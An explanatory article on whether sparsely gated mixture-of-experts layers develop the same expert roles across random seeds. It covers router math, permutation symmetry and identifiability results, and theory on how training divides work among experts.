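# Do sparsely gated neural networks develop the same functional roles from different random seeds?

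## What is sparse gating, and what would count as a stable role?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer in a neural network contains many small subnetworks, called experts. A small learned function, called the router or gate, chooses a few of them to run on each input. The gating is sparse because it leaves most experts unused on each input.

MoE layers are best known from language models, which process text as tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that it revises layer by layer. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token passes through the same large feed-forward network in each layer. An MoE layer typically replaces that network with a set of feed-forward experts and a router, as ElKady, Radwan and Raza explain in *Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), an introduction for the Vector Institute. The model can then hold far more parameters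 (the numbers that training adjusts) than it uses on a single token.

Most large language models with downloadable weights now work this way. In Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of recent designs, every entry from October and November 2026 with more than 100 billion parameters has MoE layers, and the dense entries from those months have 33 billion or fewer. Tencent's Hy4 runs 8 of 256 experts per token in each MoE layer, and Kimi K3.1 Pro runs 16 of 896. Both also have one or two "shared" experts that process every token. The question here does not cover shared experts, because the router does not choose them.

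ElKady and colleagues stress that experts are not predefined modules such as "the code expert". Each expert acquires its role during training, which starts from random numbers that differ between runs. Whether two runs divide the work among experts in the same way depends on what counts as "the same".

### How the router handles one token

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, give a compact definition of the layer. Suppose it has n experts, and let x be the vector of the current token. The router first gives each expert i a score:

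sᵢ(x) = Wᵢx + bᵢ

Here Wᵢ is a learned list of numbers, as long as x, and bᵢ is a single learned number. Wᵢx is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of Wᵢ and x. The router then keeps the k experts with the highest scores, and this set is called T(x). If two scores tie, the router ranks the expert with the smaller index i first.

Next, a function called softmax turns the scores of the selected experts into positive weights that add up to 1:

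gᵢ(x) = exp(sᵢ(x)) / Σ exp(sⱼ(x)), where the sum runs over the experts j in T(x)

Finally, each selected expert processes the token, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), where the sum runs over the experts i in T(x)

For example, suppose a token with the vector x = (2, 1) enters a layer with four experts and k = 2.

| Expert | Wᵢ | bᵢ | Score | Selected? | Weight |
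|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | yes | 0.27 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1.5 | no | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 0 | 3 | yes | 0.73 |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 | no | 0 |

Experts 3 and 1 have the two highest scores. Since exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(2) about 7.4, expert 3 gets 20.1/27.5 = 0.73 of the weight and expert 1 gets the remaining 0.27. If expert 3 outputs (4, 0) for this token and expert 1 outputs (0, 2), the layer's output is 0.73 × (4, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 2), or about (2.92, 0.54). Experts 2 and 4 contribute nothing, even though expert 2 missed selection by just half a point.

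Some models apply the softmax to all the scores before selecting experts, which is how Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) write the layer in *RouterInterp*. In the example, experts 3 and 1 would then get weights of 0.62 and 0.23, and the other 0.15 would go to experts that never run. The output would shrink to about (2.49, 0.46). Many recent models avoid this shrinkage by rescaling the weights after selection, but both versions are common, and they select the same experts for a given set of scores.

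The router makes this choice separately for each token in each MoE layer. The same word can go to different experts in different sentences, and neighbouring words can take quite different paths through the model.

### What a seed controls

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. It always determines the random weights that the experts and the router start with. In some studies it also determines the order of the training data, which matters when comparing results.

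van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, used the broader sense. They assembled ten training runs at each of five sizes of a dense language model, with the same code, data and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). The runs differed in their initial weights and in the composition of their batches, the groups of text that a model processes in one training step. Their code shuffled documents before packing them into sequences, so a new seed did more than reorder the same sequences. It produced new ones.

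Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, used "seed" in the narrower sense, for the initial weights, and controlled data order separately. Xin compared the next-token predictions of small MoE models using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. Changing the initial weights moved the predictions by 0.35, and changing the data order moved them by 0.51. These were short runs on 20 million tokens, so the ranking may not hold at scale. Still, a study that changes both at once is a harder test than one that changes only the initial weights.

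Training runs with the same seed can still produce different networks. Xin also kept the seed and the data constant and changed only how the work was split across processors, which alters the order in which the computer adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. By the end of training, the runs' predictions differed about 80% as much as those of runs with different seeds.

### Index, role and routing profile

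An expert's index is its position in its layer's list of experts. Each MoE layer has its own list, so identifying an expert takes both the layer and the index. Hy4 has 77 MoE layers with 256 routed experts each, for a total of 19,712 routed experts. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) write OLMoE-L15-E17 for expert 17 in layer 15 of the OLMoE model.

A role is what an expert does, described without its index. It consists of the inputs that the router sends to the expert and the effect of the expert's output on the rest of the model. For instance, OLMoE-L15-E17 is active inside formatting commands in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and it makes closing brackets more likely as the next token. Herbst and colleagues measure inputs and effects separately because one can be specialized when the other is not. An expert that receives tokens from text on every subject would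 look like a generalist from its inputs alone, but it might still push the model towards the same few continuations.

The input half is easier to measure, usually with a routing profile, which gives the share of an expert's traffic that comes from each class of token or text. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, including 100 digits, and one expert receives 300 of the tokens, including 90 digits. Digits make up 30% of that expert's profile but only 10% of the text, so the expert receives them at three times the base rate. Lasy and colleagues compute this ratio for text from 16 sources, such as GitHub and arXiv.

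The reverse measure, which is easily confused with this one, is the share of a class that reaches a given expert. In the same example it is 90%, because 90 of the 100 digits go to the expert. *OLMoE* (2024), the paper that introduced the model of that name, defines "domain specialization" this way and reports nearly 100% for arXiv text and the first expert in the first layer. Almost every arXiv token therefore passes through that expert, but the expert may also process many tokens from other domains. With 8 of 64 experts active per token, a router that spread tokens evenly regardless of their content would send each expert 12.5% of every domain.

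A profile also depends on the classes a researcher picks. An expert that handles only closing brackets will look unspecialised if the classes are "biology", "law" and "code", because all three contain brackets.

### Three claims about stability

People who describe expert roles as stable could mean any of the following:

- (a) Expert 3 always handles digits.
- (b) Some expert always handles digits.
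- (c) Every run has about the same number of narrow experts, whatever they handle.

The table below uses invented data to show a layer of four experts after one training run, and two possible outcomes of a second run from another seed. An expert counts as narrow if at least 90% of its traffic comes from one class, and the table gives that class and its share of the traffic. All other experts are mixed.

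| Expert index | First run | Second run, case 1 | Second run, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | punctuation (94%) | digits (95%) | mixed |
| 2 | mixed | mixed | verbs (93%) |
| 3 | digits (96%) | punctuation (93%) | mixed |
| 4 | mixed | mixed | place names (95%) |

In case 1, claim (a) fails and claim (b) holds. Expert 3 handles digits in one run and punctuation in the other, where the digit expert is at index 1. Swapping the labels 1 and 3 makes the two columns match. Someone who compared only expert 3 across the runs might wrongly conclude that training divides the work at random.

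In case 2, only claim (c) holds. No renumbering will produce a digit expert in the second run, because that run spreads digits over two mixed experts, and its narrow experts handle verbs and place names. The summary figures are still nearly the same. Both runs have two narrow experts out of four, and the average share of the main class in those experts is 95% in the first run and 94% in the second.

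The claims can also cover a whole layer. Let r(i) be the role of expert i in the first run and r′(i) its role in the second. Claim (a) is then that r′(i) = r(i) for every i. Claim (b), role stability up to relabelling, requires only that r′(π(i)) = r(i) for every i under some renumbering π. Claim (c) requires only that some summary of the roles, such as the number of narrow experts, is about equal in the two runs. In this form, (a) implies (b) and (b) implies (c), but neither converse holds.

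Real roles never match exactly, so the equals sign has to mean "close enough", and somebody has to decide how close that is. Claim (b) can also be true of only part of a layer. In case 1, the digit and punctuation experts came back, but the pair of experts labeled "mixed" could have quite different profiles from one run to the other. A careful version of (b) would state which roles returned, or what fraction of them.

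Two runs can refute a claim that something always happens, but they can't prove it, because they may agree by chance. The architecture doesn't assign roles to particular indices, so even if every run produces exactly one digit expert, that expert will be at index 3 in about one run in four. A single match at the same index is therefore weak evidence for (a) in a layer this small.

The measurements in published studies bear on different claims. Xin counted how often two runs sent the same token to experts with different index numbers, which bears on claim (a). Xin left the entry blank for runs with different seeds, explaining that "expert numbers are not comparable".

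Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide an example of (b) without (a) in *PRISM*. They trained a vision model with 15 routed experts per MoE layer to imitate three larger "teacher" models, and recorded how often each expert was active for each teacher. They then renumbered the experts from the other seeds to match the first seed as closely as possible. With the experts matched, the same broad pattern appeared in every seed they show: the teachers used different groups of experts in the early and middle layers and shared more experts in the deepest layer. This supports (b), but only at a coarse level, because there are only three classes and the comparison is qualitative. The router also receives the teacher's identity as an input, which makes a split by teacher easy to learn.

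Other measurements can show only (c). *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) scores an expert by how similar in meaning its top 20 tokens are to one another. These scores varied between seeds by 0.003 to 0.004 with one type of router and by 0.007 to 0.011 with another. The paper takes the smaller variation as a sign of "more stable specialization patterns". But the scores would be just as steady if the experts handled digits and punctuation in one run and verbs and place names in the next.

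The same limit applies to the toy models in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025). The researchers trained 100 models of ten experts for each of two ways of setting the initial weights. They pooled each set of 1,000 experts and sorted them by how many input features each one represented cleanly. This count is a sensible measure of how specialised experts tend to be, but it leaves out which features they represented, so it cannot show whether any particular role recurred across models.

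### Why this matters for naming experts

Researchers increasingly explain MoE models by labeling individual experts. Herbst and colleagues used a language model to label hundreds of them. In their account, OLMoE-L4-E3 works mostly on legal and patent documents, and Qwen3-L44-E12 responds to the administrative geography of Iran. Such labels can help someone working with those exact published weights find an expert and decide whether to remove it, edit it or monitor when it is active.

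The label can be wrong when the developer retrains the model, or when a reader applies it to MoE models in general. If (a) held, the old list of names would still be correct after retraining. If only (b) holds, the new model has a patent expert somewhere, but the developer has to find it again before editing the model. A tool that removes "expert 3 in layer 4" from the new model would delete an unrelated role without any warning. If only (c) holds, there may be no patent expert to find. The first model's labels would then describe only that run, and the developer could carry over only a general expectation about how specialised the new experts will be.

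## Why does an expert's index mean nothing outside its own training run?

The order of the experts in an MoE layer has no effect on what the layer computes. If a programmer swaps experts 3 and 7, along with the router weights used to score them, every token gets the same output. Ordinary neural networks have the same property. *Symmetries of Neural Networks*, an online note, points out that swapping any two units in a network's middle layer leaves the mapping from inputs to outputs unchanged.

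### Two changes that leave the output alone

The router's weights Wᵢ and bias bᵢ for expert i together form that expert's router row. Tran and colleagues describe two ways to change these parameters without changing the layer's output. One is to renumber the experts, as long as each router row moves with its expert. The other is to add the same vector v to every Wᵢ and the same number a to every bᵢ. If expert i moves to position j = π(i), the two changes together give:

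W′ⱼ = Wᵢ + v, b′ⱼ = bᵢ + a, E′ⱼ = Eᵢ

Renumbering has no effect because the layer adds up the experts' outputs, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The shift has no effect because it changes every expert's score for a token x by the same amount, vx + a. The experts' ranking stays the same, so the router selects the same ones. Their softmax weights also stay the same, because the shift multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, exp(vx + a), which cancels.

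Both changes are easy to check on a layer with two experts whose inputs and outputs are single numbers. The layer in the table uses dense gating, so every expert runs on every input and the softmax covers all the scores. The second version swaps the two experts and adds x + 4 to every score.

| Version | Expert | Score | Output | Score at x = 1 | Output at x = 1 | Weight at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
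| Original | 1 | 2x | 3x | 2 | 3 | 0.953 |
| Original | 2 | −x | x + 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.047 |
| Swapped and shifted | 1 | 4 | x + 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.047 |
| Swapped and shifted | 2 | 3x + 4 | 3x | 7 | 3 | 0.953 |

Both versions output 0.953 × 3 + 0.047 × 2, or about 2.953. Their outputs also match at every other x, because with two experts the softmax weights depend only on the gap between the scores, which is 3x in both versions. Swapping the experts without their router rows would change the function. At the same x, the original layer would then output 0.953 × 2 + 0.047 × 3, or about 2.047.

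A layer with four experts can be numbered in 24 ways. For one of Hy4's layers, which has 256 routed experts, the number of ways has 507 digits, and each of the model's 77 MoE layers can be numbered independently of the others. The hidden units inside each expert are also interchangeable, but Tran and colleagues set this aside to concentrate on the router.

Only softmax gating leaves the output unchanged when the same constant is added to every score. *Sigmoid Gating is More Sample Efficient than Softmax Gating* (2024) analyses a router that turns each score into a weight separately, using the function 1/(1 + exp(−s)). Adding a constant to every score then changes the weights and therefore the output, although renumbering the experts still leaves the output unchanged.

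### When must two identical layers have the same experts?

Tran and colleagues also prove a converse. Under certain conditions, two layers that compute the same function can differ only by a renumbering and a shift. For dense gating, they assume the following of each layer:

- No two experts compute the same function.
- The differences between the experts' router weights, Wᵢ − Wⱼ, are all distinct. With only two experts there is just one difference, and the condition has to mean that it isn't zero.

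The two layers must then have the same number of experts, and every expert in one has an exact counterpart in the other.

The proof sets the two outputs equal and multiplies out the softmax denominators. This leaves one term for each pairing of an expert i from the first layer with an expert j from the second:

Σ exp((Wᵢ + W′ⱼ)x + bᵢ + b′ⱼ) × (Eᵢ(x) − E′ⱼ(x)) = 0

The experts are ReLU networks, which are built from a function that replaces negative numbers with 0, so their outputs are piecewise linear. Exponentials that grow at different rates cannot cancel when their multipliers are piecewise linear. If no other pair has the same sum Wᵢ + W′ⱼ, the pair's term must therefore be zero, so Eᵢ and E′ⱼ must be the same function. The condition on the router weights ensures that there are enough such pairs to match all the experts.

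Without that condition, the conclusion can fail. Tran and colleagues give a recipe for counterexamples with three experts, each of which outputs a constant, and evenly spaced router weights of −1, 0 and 1. Simple numbers in that recipe give these two layers:

| Layer | Outputs of the three experts | Exponentials of their scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | −5, 0, 10 | exp(−x), 3, 2 exp(x) |
| B | −5, 1, 10 | 2 exp(−x), 5, 3 exp(x) |

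At x = 0, layer A outputs (−5 × 1 + 0 × 3 + 10 × 2)/6 = 2.5, and layer B outputs (−5 × 2 + 1 × 5 + 10 × 3)/10 = 2.5. The layers agree at every other x too. But the middle expert outputs 0 in layer A and 1 in layer B, so renumbering can't make the experts match. A trained router is very unlikely to have weights spaced this exactly, so the example doesn't suggest that such pairs occur in practice. It does show that two layers that compute the same function are guaranteed to have the same experts only under certain conditions.

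### What changes when the router selects only a few experts

For top-k routing with k above 1, Tran and colleagues need stronger conditions. No two experts in a layer may agree throughout any region of inputs, however small. This is hard for ReLU networks to meet. For example, max(0, x) and the constant 0 are different functions, but they agree for every negative x.

The other condition is that none of the differences between the weights of successive experts, W₁ − W₂, W₂ − W₃ and so on, is a linear combination of the others. This guarantees that the router chooses each possible set of k experts for at least one input. Tran and colleagues consider the requirement mild, because a layer usually has far fewer experts than its token vectors have entries.

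They show what can go wrong otherwise with four experts, k = 2 and single-number inputs. One router scores the experts −2x, −x, x and 2x, and another scores them −3x, −2x, 2x and 3x. Both select experts 1 and 2 when x is negative and experts 3 and 4 when it is positive. The score gap within each pair is the same in both routers, so the weights are also the same. But the routers don't differ by a shift, because the gap between experts 2 and 3 is 2x in one and 4x in the other. Those two experts never run together, so their relative scores can vary without affecting any output.

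Even when all the conditions hold, the conclusion is weaker for top-k routing than for dense gating. The router rows must be the same except for a renumbering and a shift, but matched experts have to agree only on the inputs that the router sends them.

An expert that the router doesn't select contributes nothing to the layer's output. In the four-expert example in the previous section, the router sent the token (2, 1) to experts 3 and 1. The layer's result would have been the same whatever expert 4 output for that token. Expert 4's output also has no effect on the loss for that token, so the token gives no direct signal about how to adjust the expert's weights. How an expert would respond to inputs it never receives is therefore a by-product of what it learned from other inputs. A researcher who forces such inputs through two experts may find differences that never affect either model.

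The theorem excludes k = 1, which has another symmetry. When only one expert is selected, the softmax is taken over a single score, so the expert's weight is always 1. Multiplying every router row by the same positive number therefore doesn't change the output, because the same expert still has the highest score. In the two-expert example, scores of 2 and −1 select the expert that outputs 3, and so do scores of 20 and −10.

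This scaling symmetry depends on applying softmax after selection. *Sparse MoEs meet Efficient Ensembles* (Allingham, Wenzel and colleagues, 2021) uses vision models that apply softmax to all the scores before selection. With k = 1, such a router would output 0.953 × 3, or about 2.86, for the scores 2 and −1, but almost exactly 3 for the scores 20 and −10.

### The same problem in statistics

Statisticians dealt with arbitrary numbering long before large language models existed. They call a model identifiable if different parameter values always give different probability distributions. Jiang and Tanner (1999), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures-of-Experts*, proved that an MoE model is identifiable if it is "ordered, initialized, and irreducible" and its experts' distributions meet a technical non-degeneracy condition. *Robust mixture of experts modeling using the t distribution* (2017)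 explains the three terms:

- Irreducible means that no two experts have the same parameters.
- Initialized means that the last expert's router row is all zeros, which rules out the shift.
- Ordered means that the experts are in a fixed order according to their parameter values, which rules out renumbering.

The result therefore relies on an order imposed from outside and doesn't give the indices any natural meaning. *Shifted asymmetric Laplace mixtures of experts* (2026) applies the same lemma to another family of models and states that, before the ordering, two equivalent models can still differ by a common permutation of their experts.

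Jiang and Tanner's theorem concerns the full distribution of a model's outputs, but an MoE layer in a neural network passes on only a weighted sum of its experts' outputs. Suppose layers A and B above were statistical models that picked one expert at a time and added a little noise to its output. Layer A would produce values near −5, 0 and 10, and layer B values near −5, 1 and 10, so an observer could easily tell them apart. In a neural network, the rest of the model receives only the weighted sum, so A and B are indistinguishable.

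Arbitrary numbering also causes practical trouble for statisticians, who often fit these models with samplers, programs that move through the parameter values compatible with the data. *CoCoAFusE* (2025) warns that a sampler can switch from one numbering of the experts to another partway through, and prevents this by sorting the experts by their biases or standard errors. A language model's developer could also sort experts, for instance by router bias. Expert 3 would then always have the third-smallest bias, but there is no reason to expect the expert with that rank to handle digits in every run.

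### Why every index is equally likely to get a given role

*Bayesian Inference on Mixtures of Distributions* (2008) notes that a sampler that works properly should produce no information about which component has which label. Similar reasoning applies to training from different seeds, given two premises:

1. The program draws the initial weights in the same way for every expert and every router row.
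2. The training rule ignores the numbering. If someone renumbers the experts before training, the same run unfolds with the experts renumbered throughout.

Standard training comes close to meeting the second premise. The loss doesn't depend on how the experts are numbered, so if they are renumbered, each expert gets the same update under its new index. A load-balancing rule that pushes the router to use all experts about equally doesn't depend on the numbering either. Random noise in the router is also consistent with the premise if it has the same distribution for every expert, as it does in the vision models of Allingham and colleagues.

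Suppose a run from particular initial weights ends with a digit expert at index 3. If we exchange the initial weights and router rows of experts 1 and 3 and train again on the same data, the digit expert ends up at index 1. By the first premise, the exchanged starting point was exactly as likely as the original. Every starting point that leads to a digit expert at index 3 therefore has an equally likely partner that leads to one at index 1, and the same is true of any other pair of indices. If a layer of n experts always ends up with exactly one digit expert, the probability that it is at any given index is 1/n. This is also the probability that two independent seeds put it at the same index.

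If two runs of a 256-expert layer produced the same 256 distinct roles, each role would have a 1 in 256 chance of having the same index in both runs, so on average only one would match. Comparing the experts by index would make two functionally identical layers look almost completely unrelated.

Rounding makes the second premise slightly inexact. The exchanged run could drift from the original, as Xin's runs did when only the split across processors changed. But there is no obvious reason for this drift to favour one index over another for a particular role.

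### When an index does carry information

Some design choices break the premises or limit which experts can trade places:

- Tie-breaking by index. The rule that the smaller index wins a tie rarely matters once the router rows differ. But if a developer started every router row at zero, all the scores would be equal at first, and with k = 2 the router would send every token in the first step to experts 1 and 2.
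- Shared experts. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*, write the layer's output as the plain sum of the shared experts plus the weighted sum of the routed ones. A shared expert has no router row, so it can't trade places with a routed expert. If a model lists its shared expert first, "expert 1" means something in every run. The routed experts remain interchangeable among themselves.
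- A common starting checkpoint. Allingham and colleagues build ensembles whose members all start from the same pretrained model. If that model already has experts, then expert 7 in one member and expert 7 in another descend from the same expert, and it is reasonable to expect some resemblance. Copying a single dense network into every expert is a different matter. The experts all start alike, so if the router rows are random, no index has an advantage.
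- Separate groups. Allingham and colleagues also propose a design that splits the experts into groups with a router for each. With experts 1 to 3 in one group and 4 to 6 in another, experts 1 and 2 can trade places freely, but experts 3 and 4 can't do so on their own. Only 36 of the 720 numberings of six experts keep everyone in the same group. An index then reveals which other experts share its router, though it still doesn't reveal the expert's role.

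Anyone comparing two runs by index should first check for these features, especially a shared starting checkpoint. Fine-tuning one model several times with different seeds could make roles look stable by index only because the experts had those roles before the runs began.

### Arbitrary labels do not imply recurring roles

The symmetry argument counts against claim (a), that a fixed index keeps its role, but it doesn't establish claim (b), that the same roles return under new indices. Renumbering the experts in a trained layer gives another layer with the same roles. A new seed may lead to a renumbered copy like this, or to a layer whose experts have different roles. In either case, each index could have been equally likely to get any given role.

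The converse theorems can't fill this gap because they apply only to layers that compute exactly the same function. Runs from different seeds generally don't. In Xin's small models, changing only the initial weights changed the next-token predictions. The layers also receive different inputs, because each one works on vectors produced by earlier layers that training also shaped. The same word in the same sentence can therefore arrive as a different vector in each run.

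## How does training divide the work, and what decides which expert gets which part?

At the start of training, the experts in a layer usually differ only in their random initial weights. An expert that does slightly better on some inputs tends to receive more of them, and training on those inputs makes it better still. Small differences in the initial weights or in the order of the data can therefore grow into lasting roles.

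*Adaptive mixtures of local experts* (Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton, 1991) introduced mixtures of experts. In its design, the experts compete for each training example, and the one that already fits the example best learns the most from it.

### A toy case with two experts

Suppose a layer has two experts, A and B, and each holds a single number. Training alternates between two targets, +1 and −1. Each step updates only the expert whose number is nearer the current target, moving that number halfway to the target.

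If A starts at 0.01 and B at −0.01, the target +1 is 0.99 away from A and 1.01 away from B, so A trains on it and moves to 0.505. B then trains on the target −1 and moves to −0.505. After another round, the experts are at 0.7525 and −0.7525. They began only 0.02 apart, but each will always train on the same target.

| Start of A | Start of B | First target | After one round (A, B) | After two rounds (A, B) | Final roles |
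|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.01 | +1 | 0.505, −0.505 | 0.7525, −0.7525 | A fits +1, B fits −1 |
| −0.01 | 0.01 | +1 | −0.505, 0.505 | −0.7525, 0.7525 | A fits −1, B fits +1 |
| 0.02 | 5 | +1 | −0.245, 5 | −0.311, 5 | A gets both targets, B is unused |
| 0.02 | 2.4 | +1 | −0.245, 2.4 | −0.311, 2.4 | A gets both targets, B is unused |
| 0.02 | 2.4 | −1 | −0.49, 1.7 | −0.745, 1.35 | A fits −1, B fits +1 |

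Swapping the starts of 0.01 and −0.01 swaps the roles and changes nothing else, so these roles are stable up to relabelling.

The result is different when expert A starts at 0.02 and expert B starts at 5. A is nearer to both targets, so B never moves. A ends up swinging between about 1/3 and −1/3 and never fits either target. Renumbering the experts can't turn this layer into one with a specialist for each target, so a seed can change which roles exist as well as which expert has them.

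The order of the data can have the same effect. Suppose A starts at 0.02 and B at 2.4. If +1 comes first, B remains unused. If −1 comes first, A moves far enough toward it that B is nearer to +1 when +1 arrives, so both experts are used.

### How the router joins in

The toy case uses the correct answer to pick an expert. A real router has only the input, so the feedback loop must also train it to predict which expert is likely to do well.

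Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization*, describe both halves mathematically. Suppose the router gives expert e the weight gₑ on some token, and the expert's own loss on that token is ℓₑ. The weighted average loss is L = Σ gₑℓₑ. If the weights come from a softmax, the slope of L with respect to the router's score for expert e is:

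gₑ(ℓₑ − L)

Gradient descent moves each score against its slope, so it raises the score of any expert whose loss is below the average and lowers the others. For example, suppose two experts have equal scores and losses of 0.9 and 1.1. The average is 1.0, so the slopes are −0.05 and +0.05. A step of size 1 changes the weights from 0.5 each to about 0.525 and 0.475. The better expert now has more influence on this token and similar ones, and it receives a stronger training signal from them.

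Their first theorem gives a bound on how decisive the router must become. Suppose the best expert leads every other by at least γ on all but a fraction ε of tokens, and that L exceeds the best expert's loss by G on average. The router then gives the best expert a weight of at least 1 − δ on at least this fraction of tokens:

1 − ε − G/(γδ)

If the best expert has a lead of 0.2 on 95% of tokens, G = 0.005 and δ = 0.1, then it gets at least 90% of the weight on at least 70% of tokens (1 − 0.05 − 0.25 = 0.7).

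The second theorem covers the reverse effect, of training data on an expert's performance. If nearly all of an expert's training data come from tokens on which it already leads, and training lowers its overall loss, then its loss on those tokens must also fall.

Both theorems assume that one expert has an initial lead, so they don't predict which expert will get it or on which tokens. They also average the experts' separate losses, while a language model computes one loss from the experts' combined output. Two experts that run on the same token can therefore do a job together that neither does well alone. They can also learn much the same thing, which Hu and colleagues consider a common failure. Hu's team adds two terms to the loss, one that penalizes similar activity in experts that run together and one that rewards consistent paths from layer to layer. In their largest standard MoE model,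 the two terms reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 9.68 to 9.48. The feedback loop had evidently left some redundancy.

### When the data contain clear clusters

Researchers have proved that training finds a good division of labour in some simplified settings. All the results below assume that the data come in distinct clusters, each with its own rule for mapping inputs to answers.

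Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*, studied a task with two possible labels. Each input is a set of vectors. One vector marks the cluster, one carries the label in a direction specific to that cluster, one is a decoy that points along another cluster's label direction, and the rest are noise. When decoys are as strong as real signals, a single expert of the kind they study gets at least 12.5% of inputs wrong, however large it is. An MoE layer that sends each input to one expert can learn the task almost perfectly, with a probability that approaches 1 as the vectors get longer. The proof needs several conditions:

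- There are somewhat more experts than clusters. For K clusters, the number grows like K log K, times a very slowly growing factor.
- The experts are nonlinear, and apply a cubic function to each filter's response.
- The router starts at zero, and random noise added to its scores spreads the early inputs almost evenly.
- Training rescales the updates so that experts learn at similar speeds regardless of how much traffic they get.

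Each expert contains several filters, which start in random directions. The expert comes to specialize in the cluster whose label direction best matches any of its filters at the start. Because of the cubic function, a better-aligned filter also grows faster, so the best match soon dominates. The expert becomes accurate on that cluster while it still makes many errors on the others. The router learns to send the cluster's inputs to the expert only after the expert has specialized.

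In Chen and colleagues' experiments with four clusters and eight experts, a layer with nonlinear experts averaged 99.5% accuracy over ten runs, compared with 93.0% for a layer with linear experts. The linear experts also failed to separate the clusters. They scored 1.30 on a measure of how mixed each expert's inputs were, where 0 means that every expert receives a single cluster, while the nonlinear experts scored 0.10.

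In one successful run reported in the paper, each expert received about 2,000 of the 16,000 inputs at first. By the end, experts 2, 3, 6 and 8 had one complete cluster each, and experts 1, 4, 5 and 7 received no inputs.

By the theorem, nearly every seed should recover the same clusters, since these are a property of the data, but the number of experts per cluster isn't fixed. One seed might produce three experts suited to the first cluster, and another seed only one. If all of them receive inputs, no renumbering can make the two layers match exactly, even though both contain every role. The result supports a slightly weaker form of claim (b), in which the same roles recur across seeds but the number of experts per role can vary.

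### A harder task, with a hidden shared part

*Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to predicting a continuous number. Each cluster has its own function to learn, plus a shared function multiplied by a different factor in each cluster. The factors add up to zero, so the shared function cancels out for a network that treats the data as a whole. In a case constructed in the paper, a single network never finds the shared function, but an MoE layer does because its router separates the clusters first.

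The analysis shows how a small initial advantage gives an expert its role. Let a be the alignment between one of an expert's neurons and the direction that matters for a cluster. During the first phase, a grows at a rate roughly proportional to aᵏ⁻¹, where k measures how hard the function is to detect and is greater than 2. For example, if k = 4 and two neurons start with alignments of 0.02 and 0.01, the second has only reached about 0.012 by the time the first reaches 1. The ratio between them has grown from 2 to more than 80.

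Kawata and colleagues show that, with probability at least 0.999, every cluster has at least one expert with such a head start if the number of experts is at least on the order of C log C, where C is the number of clusters. The full procedure then reaches any chosen accuracy with probability at least 0.99.

The training procedure in the theorem is less like a language model's than the conclusion might suggest. It trains the experts first, then the router, and then resets the experts to new random weights and trains them again. The division of labour survives the reset because the router already sends each cluster to particular experts. The experts' original random weights therefore determine which expert gets which cluster, even though the reset discards the weights trained from them. As in the classification result, training should recover the same clusters from almost every seed, but the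 experts assigned to them vary.

The order of the phases also matters, because the router can learn nothing useful until the experts differ enough for its gradients to show which one suits which cluster. According to the paper, experts need a long enough period of exploration before the router starts to learn.

### A guarantee for linear experts

In *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts*, Candocia, Varma and Davenport (2026) proved a theorem about a router and experts that train together. Each input comes from one of m round clusters, and the target output is a linear function of the input, plus noise, with a different function for each cluster. The layer has n experts and uses dense gating, so the theorem doesn't cover top-k selection.

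Each expert has a centre, which determines how strongly the router favours it for nearby inputs. The centres start at random data points, and each expert starts with the linear function that best fits the data around its centre. If the true clusters are far enough apart and n is at least of the order of m log m (for clusters of similar size), training brings the loss below almost any chosen level in a reasonable number of steps. The proof assumes unlimited data.

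The m log m comes from the coupon collector problem, in which coupons are drawn at random until the set is complete. Here, every cluster needs at least one centre, and the centres land at random. With four equally common clusters, four centres cover all of them only 9% of the time, eight centres 62%, and sixteen 96%. A layer with no spare experts could therefore easily miss a different cluster in each run, while one with many spares would nearly always cover them all.

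The simulations are consistent with this account. Candocia and colleagues varied m from 2 to 50 and found that success rose sharply near n = m log m, but was low near n = m when there were many clusters. Once the centres covered the clusters, experts with random starts did almost as well as those given the careful starting fit. Widely separated clusters were harder to learn with few experts, because a centre could not cross the gap to a cluster that had none.

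This theorem guarantees a low loss, but not that training will recover a particular set of experts. Its proof shows that each expert's centre stays closest to the same true cluster until training reaches the target loss, so the coarse grouping depends on where the centres start. When several experts share a cluster, however, the theorem does not determine how they divide it, and training from two seeds could produce different arrangements with equally low loss.

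In all these settings, there is one correct partition for training to find, but text may not have one. A layer could divide tokens by language, subject or part of speech, and each scheme might reduce the loss. The theorems give good reason to expect the same roles to recur when the data have a single sharp cluster structure and there are enough spare experts. They don't cover cases where several partitions are about equally good.

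### Load balancing

The feedback loop can end with one part of the network handling everything. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) describes how a slightly more responsive part can receive more examples, learn more from them and become still more dominant. This happens in the toy example when one expert starts at 0.02 and the other at 5.

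Developers usually prevent such a collapse with a load-balancing loss. For a layer with E experts, the common version is:

L_balance = E × Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that the router sends to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it before selection. Training adds this load-balancing term, multiplied by a small constant, to the prediction loss. The fractions fᵢ come from counting and provide no gradient, so the term acts through the probabilities Pᵢ, and it pushes down hardest on those of the busiest experts.

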